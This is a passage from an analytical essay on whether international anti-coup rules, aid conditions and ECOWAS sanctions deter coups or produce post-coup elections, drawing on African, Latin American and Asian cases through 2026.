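Many of the changes that could have reduced coups happened at about the same time. The Cold War ended, donors attached new conditions to aid, and multiparty elections spread in Africa. Outside pressure on coup leaders to hold a vote, which *Putsch for Democracy* (Goemans and Marinov 2008) dates from 1991, may itself make a coup less attractive. African economies then grew faster in the 2000s, just as the new African Union began suspending coup governments. Powell, Lasley and Schiel can separate the Union's effect from that of the end of the Cold War because the two were more than ten years apart, but it is much harder to separate from the effect of economic growth.

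States that accept strict rules may also have been safer to begin with. If ten stable democracies, each with a 1% yearly risk of a coup, joined an organisation with a democracy clause, and ten fragile states with a 5% risk stayed out, the members would have 80% fewer coups on average even if the clause did nothing. Wobig's comparison is open to this objection, since governments that adopt a democracy clause tend to be democracies already. But the comparison could also understate the clause's effect. Wobig notes that leaders of new democracies may join such organisations because they fear their own armies, which would mean that members face a higher risk of coups than they appear to.

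Deterred coups are hard to observe, and Paraguay in 1996 is about the closest there is to a visible example. The army commander, General Lino Oviedo, defied the president's order to step down, then gave way under pressure from neighbouring governments, the United States and the OAS. According to *The Economist*, quoted in *Coup D'État Prevention*, Paraguay would almost certainly have returned to military rule without Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. But Mercosur adopted its democracy clause only afterwards, in response to the crisis. Paraguay is therefore good evidence that outside pressure can stop a coup, but weaker evidence that a rule agreed in advance can.

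Presidents also take their own precautions against coups, which can make a rule look more effective than it is. Within a day of Gabon's coup in 2023, President Paul Biya of neighbouring Cameroon reshuffled senior defence officials, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, retired twelve generals. Uganda raised its soldiers' pay after Mugabe fell. The Foreign Policy Research Institute suggests that such measures may be why statistical studies find little evidence that coups spread between countries, even though plotters plainly watch what happens elsewhere. If no coup follows in these countries, the precautions may be the reason, rather than the African Union's rules.

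The rules may also have changed how soldiers carry out coups. Of the 67 successful African coups that Powell, Reynolds and Chacha count during the Cold War, 12 ended in the leader's death. Two of the 16 between 1990 and 2001 did, and none of the next 21. If the risk had stayed at the Cold War level, the chance of 21 coups without a leader's death would be below 2%. Plotters who hope for recognition have a reason to keep the president alive, since a living president can sign a resignation. Fewer deaths would be a benefit of the rules, but a separate one from preventing coups. Powell, Reynolds and Chacha acknowledge that nobody has properly tested this explanation.

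### Explanations of the rise since 2020

The rules may never have deterred anyone. Coups may have become rare after 2000 because African countries were richer, more peaceful and more often democratic, and returned when these conditions worsened. The recent coups partly fit this explanation. Most of the countries involved are very poor and had had coups before, and Mali and Burkina Faso faced growing jihadist violence. Soumahoro adds that sanctions did not prevent further coups in Sudan, Mali and Burkina Faso. The IMF model's success in predicting coups from domestic conditions also gives this explanation some support.

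Poverty and a history of coups cannot explain why coups became more common when they did, because the same countries were poor and had the same history when coups were rare. Insecurity is a better explanation because it did get worse, but it does little to explain the coups in Guinea, where soldiers removed the president after a disputed third term, or Gabon, where they did so after a disputed election.

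The rules may instead have deterred plotters until governments stopped enforcing them properly. Powell, Reynolds and Chacha support this explanation by comparing two very similar successions. When Togo's president, Gnassingbé Eyadéma, died in 2005, the army installed his son in place of the constitutional successor. ECOWAS imposed travel bans, asset freezes and an arms embargo, the African Union suspended Togo, and the United States ended military aid. When Chad's army did the same in 2021, the African Union did not even classify it as an unconstitutional change of government. Between 2004 and 2012, the Union had suspended every coup government, and half of the juntas had failed to keep power.

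Some observers warned immediately after Mugabe's fall that accepting it would encourage other plotters. They made this prediction before the new wave of coups, so it deserves more weight than explanations offered afterwards. Mali's 2021 coup also fits the prediction, because it followed the African Union's quick readmission of the country after its 2020 coup.

The timing of other lenient decisions fits less well. The Union accepted Aziz's election in Mauritania in 2009 and Sisi's in Egypt in 2014, and it didn't carry out its threats against Burkina Faso's military in 2014. Yet there were historically few coups from 2015 to 2018. Dersso and Shewadeg argue that the Union made coups "profitable again" by letting coup leaders stand for election in Chad in 2024 and Gabon in 2025. But nine of the eleven coups they count had happened by August 2023. Those two elections can directly explain at most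 the other two, in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, and Dersso and Shewadeg themselves call the Union's leniency only part of the cause. Plotters before 2023 could have drawn the same lesson from Egypt, but that wouldn't explain why they took so long to act on it.

Suspension also remained common. The Union suspended eight of the nine states that had coups since 2020. The bigger change was in how much a suspended government could obtain elsewhere. The Foreign Policy Research Institute points out that coup leaders now have more foreign powers to turn to than they did during the Cold War. After Niger's coup, Russia warned ECOWAS against military action, and Mali and Burkina Faso formed a security pact with the new junta. Russian support cannot have been the main cause of Mali's coups, since Russian fighters arrived there only at the end of 2021. But officers in Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in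 2023 could see that a junta shunned by the West could still find foreign partners.

An outside sponsor can encourage one coup and then prevent the next. In Goemans and Marinov's model, Russian protection raises β, the chance that a successful plotter keeps power. It then lowers α, the chance that other officers can overthrow him, as it apparently did in Niger in August 2026. French troops had a similar effect in Gabon in 1964, when they reinstated President Léon M'ba and, according to some accounts, discouraged coups in other former French colonies. If the Sahel's juntas survive for the next few years, the number of coups there will fall, but not because of the anti-coup rules.

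A combination of causes best fits these dates. The rules probably deterred some coups in the 2000s, when plotters could expect a penalty and had few other sources of support. Later, worsening security gave more officers a reason to attempt a coup, and foreign sponsors made the penalty easier to bear. Weak enforcement probably contributed to the rise in coups, although there is little evidence that it started the rise.

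The record in the Americas also suggests that weak enforcement alone does not bring coups back. Powell and Thyne recorded 145 coups and attempts in Latin America between 1950 and 1999. Coups there have stayed rare since 2001, even though the OAS has applied its Democratic Charter inconsistently. But the region is richer than the Sahel and has no comparable jihadist insurgencies, so its record cannot show what would have happened in Mali under stricter rules.

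### What would separate the explanations

Researchers could fit a model like the IMF's using only domestic conditions and coups from before 2000, then use it to predict the number of coups in later years. If the rules never mattered, the predictions should be about right for both the low numbers of the 2000s and the high numbers since 2020. If the rules worked for a time, the model should predict too many coups for the 2000s and be more accurate for the years after enforcement weakened. The correct predictions for 2020 to 2023 fit either explanation, so the 2000s are the more useful test. The model would need to include economic growth, because otherwise researchers could credit the rules with a drop in coups that the boom of the 2000s caused.

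It would also help to repeat Powell, Lasley and Schiel's test of leverage with data up to 2026, comparing governments that have an outside sponsor with those that don't. If penalties deter, coup attempts should have risen most where a sponsor could replace lost aid, even among countries with similar levels of violence. If attempts rose just as much in countries with no likely sponsor, insecurity would be the better explanation.

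The most direct evidence would come from the plotters. Trials of officers whose coups failed, and interviews with officers who considered a coup and decided against it, could show whether they discussed suspension and sanctions, and whether they expected an election to end these penalties. But few of them have much reason to tell the truth. An officer on trial may claim that he planned to hand over power quickly, and one who backed out from fear may say that he respected the constitution. Letters and messages from before the attempt would be more reliable.

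## Whether the rules produced elections or only promises of them

Competitive elections followed successful coups much more often after 1990. In *Coups and Democracy*, Goemans and Marinov find that 59 of the 218 successful coups between 1945 and 1990 (27%) were followed by a competitive election within five years, compared with 31 of 43 (72%) between 1991 and 2006. "Competitive" means roughly that voters had a choice. The vote could still be unfair, and the coup leader could run and win.

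### Aid and the timing of elections

To explain the change, Goemans and Marinov estimated, for each year after a coup, the chance that a country still without a competitive election would hold one. They allowed the effect of aid dependence to differ before and after the end of the Cold War. After 1990, the estimated chance was about 13% a year where aid dependence was low and 30% where it was high. If those chances stayed constant, half of the low-aid countries and 83% of the high-aid countries would hold an election within five years of a coup. Half of the high-aid countries would do so within two years.

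Donors reduced aid by roughly 20% on average in the year of a coup. That average probably combines complete suspensions after some coups with no response to others. Part of the fall may not have been a penalty, since aid projects also stall when a government collapses. But a 20% cut can still hurt. In Niger in 1999, aid paid for about 80% of the operating budget, so a cut of that size would have left a gap of about 16% of that budget.

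Aid dependence made no difference before 1991, which is good evidence that aid-dependent countries are not simply more likely to vote after coups. The effect of broader donor pressure is harder to rule out. In the 1990s donors pressed all sorts of governments to hold multiparty elections, including dictators who had never faced a coup, so an aid-dependent country might have voted at about the same time without a coup. Goemans and Marinov's comparison shows that aid mattered among countries that had coups, but not how much of the effect came from penalties for the coup itself.

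Their model implies that outside pressure also changes which coups are worth attempting. A larger share of the coups that still occur should then be led by people who would accept an election or expect to win one, so the share of coups followed by elections could rise even if no coup leader changed his plans.

Their totals give a rough idea of how much this could explain. Coups with no competitive election within five years fell from about 3.5 a year before 1991 to 0.75 a year afterwards, while coups followed by such an election rose from about 1.3 a year to 1.9. If only the first rate had changed, the share of coups followed by elections would still have risen from 27% to 63%. Most of the increase could therefore have come from fewer coups by would-be permanent rulers. The rest must have another cause, such as coup leaders giving in to pressure and holding a vote they had not planned. The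 totals cannot show how many would-be rulers never attempted a coup and how many seized power and then gave in.

### What a coup is worth under different rules

A rule can produce elections, or promises of them, without preventing many coups, as an example with invented numbers shows. As in the earlier example, a coup succeeds with probability 0.6, but failure is now worth −60 to the plotter, because he may be imprisoned or killed. Lasting power is worth 100 to him. Without a rule, the attempt is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36, so he makes it if his only alternative is worth nothing.

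If a penalty makes defiance worth only 30, while holding an election and then leaving is worth 40, the plotter would choose the election. The coup attempt is then worth 0.6 × 40 − 24 = 0, so he no longer gains anything by trying. But if he can stand in the election himself and expects 80 from doing so, the attempt is worth 24. If outsiders suspend the penalty as soon as he promises a vote, he may keep nearly everything he wanted. With success worth 95, the attempt is worth 33, almost as much as without the rule.

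| What the plotter expects to do if he succeeds | Value of success | Value of the attempt | What follows a successful coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep power, with no rule | 100 | 36 | No election |
| Hold an election and leave | 40 | 0 | An election and a new leader |
| Hold an election and stand in it | 80 | 24 | An election he may well win |
| Promise an election to suspend the penalty | 95 | 33 | An announced date |

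Simply counting elections would treat the second and third rows as the same result, though the rule deters the plotter in only one of them. The African Union's eligibility rule is meant to prevent the outcome in the third row. Asiedu's *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa* describes how courts in both countries certified elections that turned coup leaders into constitutional presidents.

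Ruling out the fourth row depends on how often outsiders detect a coup leader's false promise. Suppose they do so with probability *q*, then restore the penalty and leave him to hold a vote and go. The attempt is then worth 33 × (1 − *q*), or 16.5 at even odds. In this example, he can expect to gain something from a coup unless outsiders are certain to detect the false promise. He would probably not attempt one for a very small gain, because staying in the barracks is usually worth something too.

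### Elections and freedom

The political scientist Oisín Tansey has a less hopeful view of the coups since the Cold War. He finds that only two of 34 coups between 1991 and 2009 led to a "Free" rating from Freedom House five years later. The average gain was 0.8 points on Polity, an index that runs from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). He accepts that coup leaders now face a tougher international environment than their predecessors did. But in a 2016 post on Oxford University Press's blog, he warns against treating this as good news for democracy, because coups more often lead to instability and repression.

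Tansey's figures are compatible with those of Goemans and Marinov, because a country can hold a competitive election within five years of a coup and still have a government that jails its opponents or controls the courts. The two counts use different lists of coups, but together they suggest that elections became the usual result of a coup, though political freedom remained rare.

"Free" is also a demanding standard. Many of these countries had not been free before their coups, and few poor countries become free within five years for any reason. The small Polity gain is hard to interpret because it averages coups against dictators with coups against elected governments. If one country rises ten points after losing a dictator and another falls eight after losing an elected president, the average gain is only one point. A better test would compare each country with a similar one that had no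 coup.

### Coups against dictators

Coups against dictatorships are the most favourable cases for a link between coups and democracy, because there was no democracy to destroy. Between 1950 and 1989, 14% of successful coups against dictatorships led to democracy within two years, compared with 40% from 1990 to 2015. But the most common result in both periods was a new dictatorship, which followed 56% of these coups during the Cold War and 50% afterwards. The share that only replaced one leader with another from the same regime fell from 32% to 10%.

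Researchers disagree about whether the coups caused the democratic transitions. One test compares the years just after a coup with other years under the same dictatorship. This accounts for lasting differences between regimes, including whether the military was already in charge, since military regimes have more coups and are more likely to become democracies anyway. Across 285 dictatorships, recent coups since 1990 raised the chance of a new dictatorship by an estimated 27%, but their effect on the chance of democracy was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

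This method leaves out many of the quick transitions that anti-coup rules are supposed to encourage. If a junta hands over to an elected government within two years of taking power, its whole time in office falls shortly after a coup. It adds nothing to the estimate because there is no calmer period under the same regime to compare it with. From 1990 to 2015 there were 16 regimes this short-lived, and eight of them ended in democracy.

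Comparing years within the same country, instead of the same regime, brings most of these cases back into the analysis and makes the association between recent coups and democracy positive. But four of the eight regimes, in Mali in 2012, Sierra Leone in 1997, and Thailand in 1991 and 2006, had replaced a democracy, so it would be odd to credit those coups with the democracy that followed. The other four are Haiti in 1988, Guinea-Bissau in 2003, Niger in 2010 and Egypt in 2011, and Egypt's elected president stayed in office only a year. A result that depends so much on four countries could easily change as new coups occur.

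Researchers also disagree about when coups have promoted democracy. According to *Coups, Justification, and Democracy* (Yukawa, Kushima and Hidaka 2019), Thyne and Powell, who compiled the standard list of coups, found that coups did so throughout the period from 1950 to 2008. If so, neither the end of the Cold War nor the anti-coup rules could be the main reason. But the result weakens when the comparison accounts for military regimes.

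The rise from 14% to 40% is encouraging but not decisive evidence that the rules work. It fits Goemans and Marinov's view that outside pressure now leads more coup leaders to hold a vote. But it could also have happened because dictatorships were becoming weaker for other reasons and coups were only the last step in their collapse.

### Egypt, Fiji and their sponsors

Tansey argues that results are weak because coup leaders with powerful friends can resist pressure from everyone else. Egypt is his clearest example. Saudi Arabia quickly praised the army's removal of Mohamed Morsi in 2013 and joined other Gulf states in putting together the $12 billion package described earlier. That package was worth roughly nine years of US military aid to Egypt, which is about $1.3 billion a year.

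Egypt nevertheless held a presidential election less than a year after the coup. The Gulf states had not made their money conditional on one, so Sisi must have had other reasons. He may have wanted to satisfy Washington and the African Union, or to show Egyptians that he had a mandate. Either way, Gulf support made it easier for him to ignore complaints about the quality of the vote. An outside sponsor can weaken a rule without stopping an election, by letting the coup leader hold one he is sure to win.

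Fiji shows how a sponsor can help a coup leader put off a promised vote. Commodore Frank Bainimarama, the head of the armed forces, took power in December 2006. In 2007 his government promised the European Union an election by early 2009, but it later abandoned that date. The EU withheld money for Fiji's sugar industry, and the Commonwealth and the Pacific Islands Forum suspended the country, but China continued to provide aid and loans. Bainimarama did not hold an election until September 2014, which he won.

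The penalties on Fiji were real, but Bainimarama could withstand them. He also seems to have felt less need than many coup leaders to sound like a democrat. Soon after taking power he said that democracy was a good thing but "must not be used to hide corruption", in a statement quoted by Yukawa and colleagues. Fiji did eventually hold an election, so it counts as a success if there is no deadline, but as a failure if the deadline is five years.

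### Niger in 1999 and Cambodia in 1997

Niger and Cambodia had no sponsor willing to replace Western and Japanese aid. In both countries, the coup leaders received aid after giving donors assurances about elections. Both countries held the elections, but the consequences for the coup leaders were very different.

In Niger, Major Wanké's guards killed President Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara in the coup of April 1999. Wanké said that he would "reintroduce democracy to Niger" and gave the European Union the assurances already described. He kept his word and did not stand in the presidential election that autumn. Mamadou Tandja won it and took office in December. A new constitution had meanwhile given an amnesty to those who carried out the coups of 1996 and 1999. This made leaving power much less dangerous for Wanké, which in the illustrative example would raise the value of leaving above 40. By protecting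 coup leaders from punishment, an amnesty can help to produce an election, but it also weakens deterrence.

In July 1997, Hun Sen, one of Cambodia's two prime ministers, ousted the other, Prince Norodom Ranariddh. The United States suspended aid, the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN postponed Cambodia's admission, and the country's seat at the United Nations stayed empty. Hun Sen assured foreign governments that the election due in 1998 would go ahead. Japan resumed its aid, and both Japan and the European Union helped pay for the vote. Ranariddh returned from exile to take part under a Japanese plan. Hun Sen's party won, and he remained prime minister until 2023.

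Aid gave donors real influence in Cambodia, since it helped bring Ranariddh back and probably made the election harder to cancel. But the election had been scheduled before the coup. Cambodia's example would encourage plotters elsewhere, because Hun Sen offered donors only a vote they would have had anyway and entered it with his main rival's forces already defeated.

Niger's later history shows that even an honest election may not prevent another coup. In February 2010, soldiers calling themselves the Supreme Council for the Restoration of Democracy removed Tandja, who had outstayed his term. They held a vote in 2011, and the opposition leader Mahamadou Issoufou became president. Soldiers overthrew his elected successor in 2023. Donors could fairly say that the soldiers behind the 1999 and 2010 coups kept their promises of elections. But officers may have learned from both that a coup followed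 by a prompt election carries little risk.

### Why some coup leaders want a vote

Coup leaders can also want elections for their own reasons. Grewal and Kureshi (2019) point out in *How to Sell a Coup* that coup leaders have to justify both how they took power and why they should rule. An election can help with both, because the leaders can say that voters have approved what they did.

Grewal and Kureshi argue that claiming legitimacy through elections is less attractive to a leader who has overthrown an elected government, and that he is therefore less likely to hold an election than one who has overthrown a dictator. A coup leader who says that votes give him the right to rule is close to admitting that they gave his predecessor the same right. Although removing an elected president brings louder demands for a vote, he may find it easier to say that the country needed discipline or honest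 administration. Nigeria's 1983 coup, one of their two case studies, fits this argument well. General Muhammadu Buhari overthrew an elected president, denounced corruption and set no date for a return to civilian rule.

Grewal and Kureshi argue that the exception is a leader tied to American military aid. Their other case is Egypt, where Sisi removed an elected president in 2013 and did hold an election. They tested both claims on military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014.

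The exception closely resembles the ban in Section 7008, which applies only when the ousted leader was duly elected, mostly stops military aid, and ends after an election. If American military aid makes a difference only in these cases, the ban is an obvious possible reason, but the data begin almost forty years before Congress passed it. Even without the ban, American officials could have pressed friendly armies for elections, and officers who depended on American equipment might have wanted to please Washington. The ban would be a more convincing explanation if the exception appeared only after the mid-1980s.

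Egypt does not settle whether the rules produced elections, because the United States never invoked Section 7008 there. In October 2013 the Obama administration did withhold some military equipment and cash, and tied their release to progress towards an elected civilian government. The statute sets a similar condition, but officials imposed this one as policy and could adjust it. Egypt's generals therefore had reason to think that an election would help, but less reason to think it had to be fair.

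Grewal and Kureshi's argument also seems to conflict with Goemans and Marinov's observation that democracies overthrown by coups often return to elections quickly. They may differ because they cover different periods. Most coups since 1946 took place during the Cold War, when a general who had overthrown an elected government could often find a superpower that would tolerate the coup. Since the Cold War ended, donors have objected most to coups against elected governments, so the pattern may have changed.

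### The reasons coup leaders give

Goemans and Marinov, like Grewal and Kureshi, record whether elections took place, and Tansey records how free countries were afterwards, so none of this evidence measures promises. Bermeo counted promises in takeover statements, but only for coups against democracies. Yukawa and colleagues looked at the reasons given for all 106 successful coups from 1975 to 2014, using the same seven-day standard of success as Powell and Thyne.

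They collected official statements, press conferences and interviews, mostly from newspapers and news databases. They counted a statement if it gave a reason for the coup and came from the people who carried it out or from a civilian leader installed afterward. They sorted the reasons into eight categories: democracy, economic performance, governance, domestic instability, international threats, ideology, conflict between the government and the military, and other reasons. A coup could fall into several categories. A statement went into the democracy category if it justified the coup using a word beginning "democra-", an appeal to human rights or the rule of law, or an attack on dictatorship.

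They deliberately left out speeches about how the new government would rule. An officer who announces an election date therefore counts as appealing to democracy only if he also gives democracy as a reason for the coup. One who says he acted to save democracy counts even if he offers no date. The results are good evidence about how coup leaders want others to see the takeover, but only indirect evidence about promises of elections.

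Coup leaders gave a reason in 99 of the 106 cases. They rarely mentioned disputes between the government and the army, although researchers often identify these as the real cause. Ideology disappeared as a reason after the Cold War, and democracy became much more common. The names of the new ruling bodies began to refer to democracy later. None did before 2000, but three out of eight did between 2005 and 2009. In 2012, Mali's junta called itself the National Committee for the Reestablishment of Democracy.

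General Sani Abacha justified two Nigerian coups in different ways, although Yukawa and colleagues treat both as similar power struggles among senior officers. When he announced the coup of August 1985, he talked about economic mismanagement, a lack of accountability and falling living standards. When he took power himself in 1993, he said that his government was determined to "enthrone a lasting and true democracy". He then ruled until his death in 1998 without holding the presidential election that would have replaced him.

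Lieutenant Colonel Amadou Toumani Touré used similar words and meant them. After overthrowing Mali's dictator in March 1991, he said that one of his main aims was "to install multi-party politics", and he handed over to an elected president the next year. In Sierra Leone in 1992, Captain Valentine Strasser promised to return the country to "true multiparty democracy". He drew heavy criticism at home and abroad for delaying elections, and his deputy removed him in January 1996, shortly before they took place. The statements of Abacha, Touré and Strasser would all fall into the same category, and a listener could not have predicted from any of them what would happen next.

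Sudan's coups of 1985 and 1989 make it even harder to argue that coup leaders' words predict elections. Field Marshal Abdel Rahman Suwar al-Dahab, who led the first, talked about preventing bloodshed and preserving the country's unity. He also promised to hand over power by April 1986, and did so after an election. Yukawa and colleagues contrast him with Omar al-Bashir, who they say presented his 1989 coup as a way to achieve democracy. But the statement they quote from Bashir, who had just overthrown an elected government, calls for "emancipation from the false democracy", which sounds at least as much like an attack on democracy. Their own rules exclude statements critical of democracy. Such judgements are unavoidable in this kind of dataset, and with only a few coups in each five-year period, two or three judgements could noticeably change the percentages.

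### Whether the rules changed the words

Yukawa and colleagues attribute the rise of democratic language to foreign reactions. To support this, they collected separate data on criticism, sanctions and broken diplomatic ties within two months of each coup. Foreign states and international organisations criticised 47 of the coups, including 39 (83%) on democratic grounds. Regional organisations criticised 28, including 15 (54%) on democratic grounds. Criticism by foreign states began to rise in the late 1980s, and criticism by regional organisations rose later.

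Some coup leaders knew about the change. General Raoul Cédras, who overthrew Haiti's president in 1991, said he could understand that "an elected President cannot be forced out like this" under the new world order. Baré Maïnassara, who led a coup in 1996 and was later the victim of another, said in 1996 that he and his fellow officers had known theirs "would not win us applause internationally". Pierre Buyoya, who took power in Burundi the same year, said he had heard that coups were no longer acceptable and that he fully understood the principle. These remarks show that the three men expected foreign criticism and tried to answer it, but that expecting it did not stop them.

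The timing makes it harder to argue that written rules had an effect in Africa. Touré, Strasser, Abacha, Baré Maïnassara and Buyoya all made their statements before the OAU first refused to accept a coup government, in 1997, and before it adopted a general rule, the Lomé Declaration, in 2000. The Declaration cannot explain what they said, but conditions on Western aid could, as could the wider turn towards multiparty politics. The new names for juntas did appear after the Declaration, but there are only a handful of them.

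Coup leaders then used democratic language less often, just when the African rule was most strictly enforced. Yukawa and colleagues find that the share of coups justified in terms of democracy fell from 75% to 44% in the early 2010s, as more coup leaders talked about the economy and good government. They connect this with a decline in foreign criticism since 2005. But the African Union suspended every coup government between 2004 and 2012, according to the ACCORD article discussed earlier. If suspensions were the reason African coup leaders talked about democracy, they should have continued to do so.

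The decline may also be due to chance. The percentages appear to represent six coups out of eight in the late 2000s and four out of nine in the early 2010s. If nothing had changed, a drop that large would still happen about one time in five. The nine also seem to include the 2014 removal of Ukraine's president by a parliamentary vote after he had fled, which many people would not call a coup. Yukawa and colleagues accept that the trend may be an aberration, although they think it is real.

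They also acknowledge that they have not fully examined whether coup leaders changed what they said because foreign attitudes changed. Bermeo's count does not fully examine this either. Both show that democratic language became more common, but neither compares coup leaders who faced a particular anti-coup rule with similar ones who did not. The evidence that outside pressure produced elections is therefore much better than the evidence that any rule produced promises of them.

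The two kinds of data could be combined. Yukawa and colleagues note that an election after a coup may fulfil an earlier pledge, or may be one the officers never intended but had to accept after a miscalculation. Their data could help separate these cases, but they do not report how often leaders who appealed to democracy went on to hold an election. With that figure and a list of announced election dates, researchers could see whether promises became less reliable as they became more common.

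### Audiences at home

The main rival explanation is that coup leaders promise elections because their own citizens want them. Officers who have just seized power need civil servants to come to work, crowds to stay peaceful, and other soldiers not to try a coup of their own. A promise to leave soon helps with all three.

Recent surveys suggest that such a promise would be popular in much of Africa. An online article in the Journal of Democracy reports that 54% of people would support a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power, rising to 58% among those aged 18 to 25. But it also reports that in a later round of surveys by Afrobarometer, an African polling network, a large majority of those who supported military intervention against bad leaders wanted the army to hand power back to elected civilians afterwards. A coup leader who wants to keep these people's support therefore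 has a good reason to promise a vote, even if donors ignore the promise.

People at home can also make a coup leader keep his promise of elections. In Sudan in 1985, some members of the government opposed holding an election, but according to Yukawa and colleagues, the military council went ahead because protests had begun to grow. This happened during the Cold War, before Western donors routinely attached political conditions to aid. More generally, coups that coincide with popular mobilisation are more likely to lead to democratic reform.

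Domestic and foreign pressure are difficult to separate because both increased in the early 1990s, when protesters across Africa and donors were calling for multiparty elections. Each may also have strengthened the other, since protesters could cite frozen aid as evidence of what a junta was costing the country, and donors could cite the protests as evidence that they were not imposing a foreign idea.

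Yukawa and colleagues' sources may make foreign audiences look more important than they were. Much of their material comes from English-language news organisations, and they included interviews that officers gave to foreign reporters. Those reporters probably asked more about democracy after 1991, and officers had reason to answer them differently than they spoke on local radio. Comparing broadcasts in national languages with statements to the foreign press would show whether coup leaders made the same promises to both audiences.

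Comparing juntas that depended on aid with juntas that didn't, as Goemans and Marinov did for elections, would also help test whether foreign penalties explain the language. If they do, aid-dependent juntas should appeal to democracy more often. Abacha's case is a small piece of evidence against this. Nigeria earned most of its foreign income from oil and received very little aid for its size, yet in 1993 Abacha talked about democracy as readily as Touré had in Mali.

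## ECOWAS sanctions and the election dates they obtained, 2001 to 2026

ECOWAS has bargained over election dates more openly than the African Union or the OAS. Between 2020 and 2022 it obtained four dates from coup governments, two from Mali and one each from Burkina Faso and Guinea. All four dates passed without an election, and only Guinea has since held one.

### The 2001 Protocol and the 2012 Act

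Article 1 of ECOWAS's *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001) requires all leaders to come to power through free and fair elections. It also declares "zero tolerance for power obtained or maintained by unconstitutional means". At least four of the presidents who signed it, including Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia, had first come to power in coups.

The word "maintained" extends the rule to presidents who overstay their terms. ECOWAS applied it this way in October 2009, when it suspended Niger because Tandja had extended his own time in office. The African Union did not suspend Niger over this. Article 1 also bars serving soldiers from running for elective office. Ejime (2026), in *Ecowas*, accuses Guinea's Doumbouya of breaking that rule.

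Under Article 45, ECOWAS may impose sanctions if democracy is "abruptly brought to an end by any means" or if there are massive human rights violations. The mildest sanction is to stop supporting the state's candidates for posts in international organisations. ECOWAS can also refuse to hold meetings in the country or, at most, suspend it from decision-making bodies while it goes on paying its dues. The members' heads of state decide, and the article sets no deadline for them. It also does not require an election before a suspended state returns.

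None of these penalties would cost a junta much money. ECOWAS's *Supplementary Act A/SP.13/02/12 on Sanctions Against Member States* (2012) added heavier ones, including a halt to loans, an arms embargo, travel bans and asset freezes for leaders and their families, and "use of legitimate force". Article 12 bars coup leaders and their accomplices from standing for president, and applies the same ban to governments that change the constitution to stay in power. As written, the ban is stricter on incumbents than the African Union's eligibility rule.

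The Act's list of sanctions does not include border closures or trade bans, the measures that have hurt most. The list begins with the words "may include", so the heads of state can argue that it allows other measures. The Act also rules out any appeal to a court against sanctions.

### Why ECOWAS could hurt its members

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger are landlocked, and much of their trade passes through the ports of Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo and Benin. All three share the CFA franc with five other West African states. The regional central bank in Dakar holds their governments' accounts, so a government that loses access to its accounts cannot make payments even when it has the money. The three governments also borrow on a regional bond market. Niger bought about 70% of its electricity from Nigeria.

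These measures work better against some countries than others. Guinea, for example, has a coast and its own currency. When its junta had made little progress on a timetable by September 2022, ECOWAS recalled ambassadors, stopped funding from its own financial institutions and froze the assets of named individuals (ECOWAS, *Final Communique*, 2022), but it did not close the borders.

Economic pressure worked quickly after Mali's coup of March 2012. ECOWAS closed the borders and cut Mali off from the central bank on 2 April. Four days later the coup leader, Captain Amadou Sanogo, agreed to hand over power to the head of the National Assembly, and Mali elected a president in 2013. But Sanogo was unusually weak. He was losing the north to rebels, had no outside sponsor, and faced neighbours who were united against him.

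### Mali, 2020 to 2022

After soldiers overthrew President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta in August 2020, ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali and stopped financial flows. On 15 September the junta agreed to an 18-month transition under a civilian-led government. ECOWAS lifted these sanctions in early October, well over a year before the election was due.

When Goïta overthrew that government in May 2021, ECOWAS suspended Mali but did not bring back the economic sanctions, and insisted on an election by 27 February 2022. Late in 2021, seeing no sign of preparations for the election, it imposed travel bans and asset freezes on members of the government.

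On 31 December the junta sent ECOWAS a new calendar that set the presidential election for the end of December 2026, which would have extended the whole transition to six and a half years. ECOWAS's mediator, the former Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan, visited Mali on 5 January, and three days later the junta offered December 2025 instead. The junta blamed insecurity for the delay, according to DW's *West African leaders agree on sanctions after Mali coup* (2022).

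Meeting in Accra on 9 January, the heads of state called this "totally unacceptable". ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2022) from that summit lists their measures:

- Members recalled their ambassadors and closed their land and air borders with Mali.
- They stopped trade and financial transactions, except for food, medicine, fuel and electricity.
- They froze the state's assets in central and commercial banks, including those of state companies.
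- They cut Mali off from the regional development banks.

The monetary union also shut Mali out of its financial markets, according to Leiden University's *ECOWAS imposes heavy sanctions on Mali following refusal to hold elections* (2022). ECOWAS put its Standby Force, drawn from members' armies, on alert. Under the communiqué, "gradual lifting" of the sanctions depended on an agreed calendar and satisfactory progress in carrying it out.

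Mali recalled its own ambassadors and closed its side of the borders, and large crowds joined a protest the junta had called against the sanctions. By July the government had missed more than $300 million in debt payments, largely because it could not move its money. Consumer prices rose by almost 10% in 2022, though the war in Ukraine was raising food prices everywhere. The economy still grew by more than 3%, and gold, Mali's main export, does not depend on the region's ports.

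The blockade also had gaps. Guinea's junta kept its border open, and Mauritania, outside ECOWAS, went on trading. Soumahoro finds that some states even increased their cooperation with Mali's rulers. The sanctions also hurt members that complied, especially Senegal, because Mali was its largest export market. In March the monetary union's court ordered the union to suspend its sanctions, but member governments kept them in place.

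In June 2022 Goïta decreed a 24-month transition, counted from March, and his government then set the presidential election for February 2024. On 3 July ECOWAS lifted the economic and financial sanctions, just under six months after imposing them. It kept Mali's suspension and the measures against individuals in place.

The new date was 22 months earlier than the junta's last offer in January, but two years later than the date the junta had missed. By first asking for December 2026, the junta had made a two-year delay look like a concession. Mali had passed a new electoral law, which counted as progress, but ECOWAS lifted all its economic sanctions at once, about 19 months before the vote was due.

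Mali held a constitutional referendum in June 2023. That September the government postponed the presidential election without setting a new date, citing technical reasons that included a dispute with a French company over voter data. It dissolved all political parties in May 2025. In July it gave Goïta a five-year mandate, renewable without an election. Serving it in full would keep him in office more than three years past the December 2026 date that ECOWAS rejected.

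### Burkina Faso and Guinea

President Roch Kaboré of Burkina Faso attended the Accra summit on 9 January 2022. His army overthrew him on 24 January, even though the officers could see the sanctions ECOWAS was imposing on neighbouring Mali. Two other presidents at the summit, Niger's Mohamed Bazoum and Guinea-Bissau's Embaló, also later lost power to soldiers.

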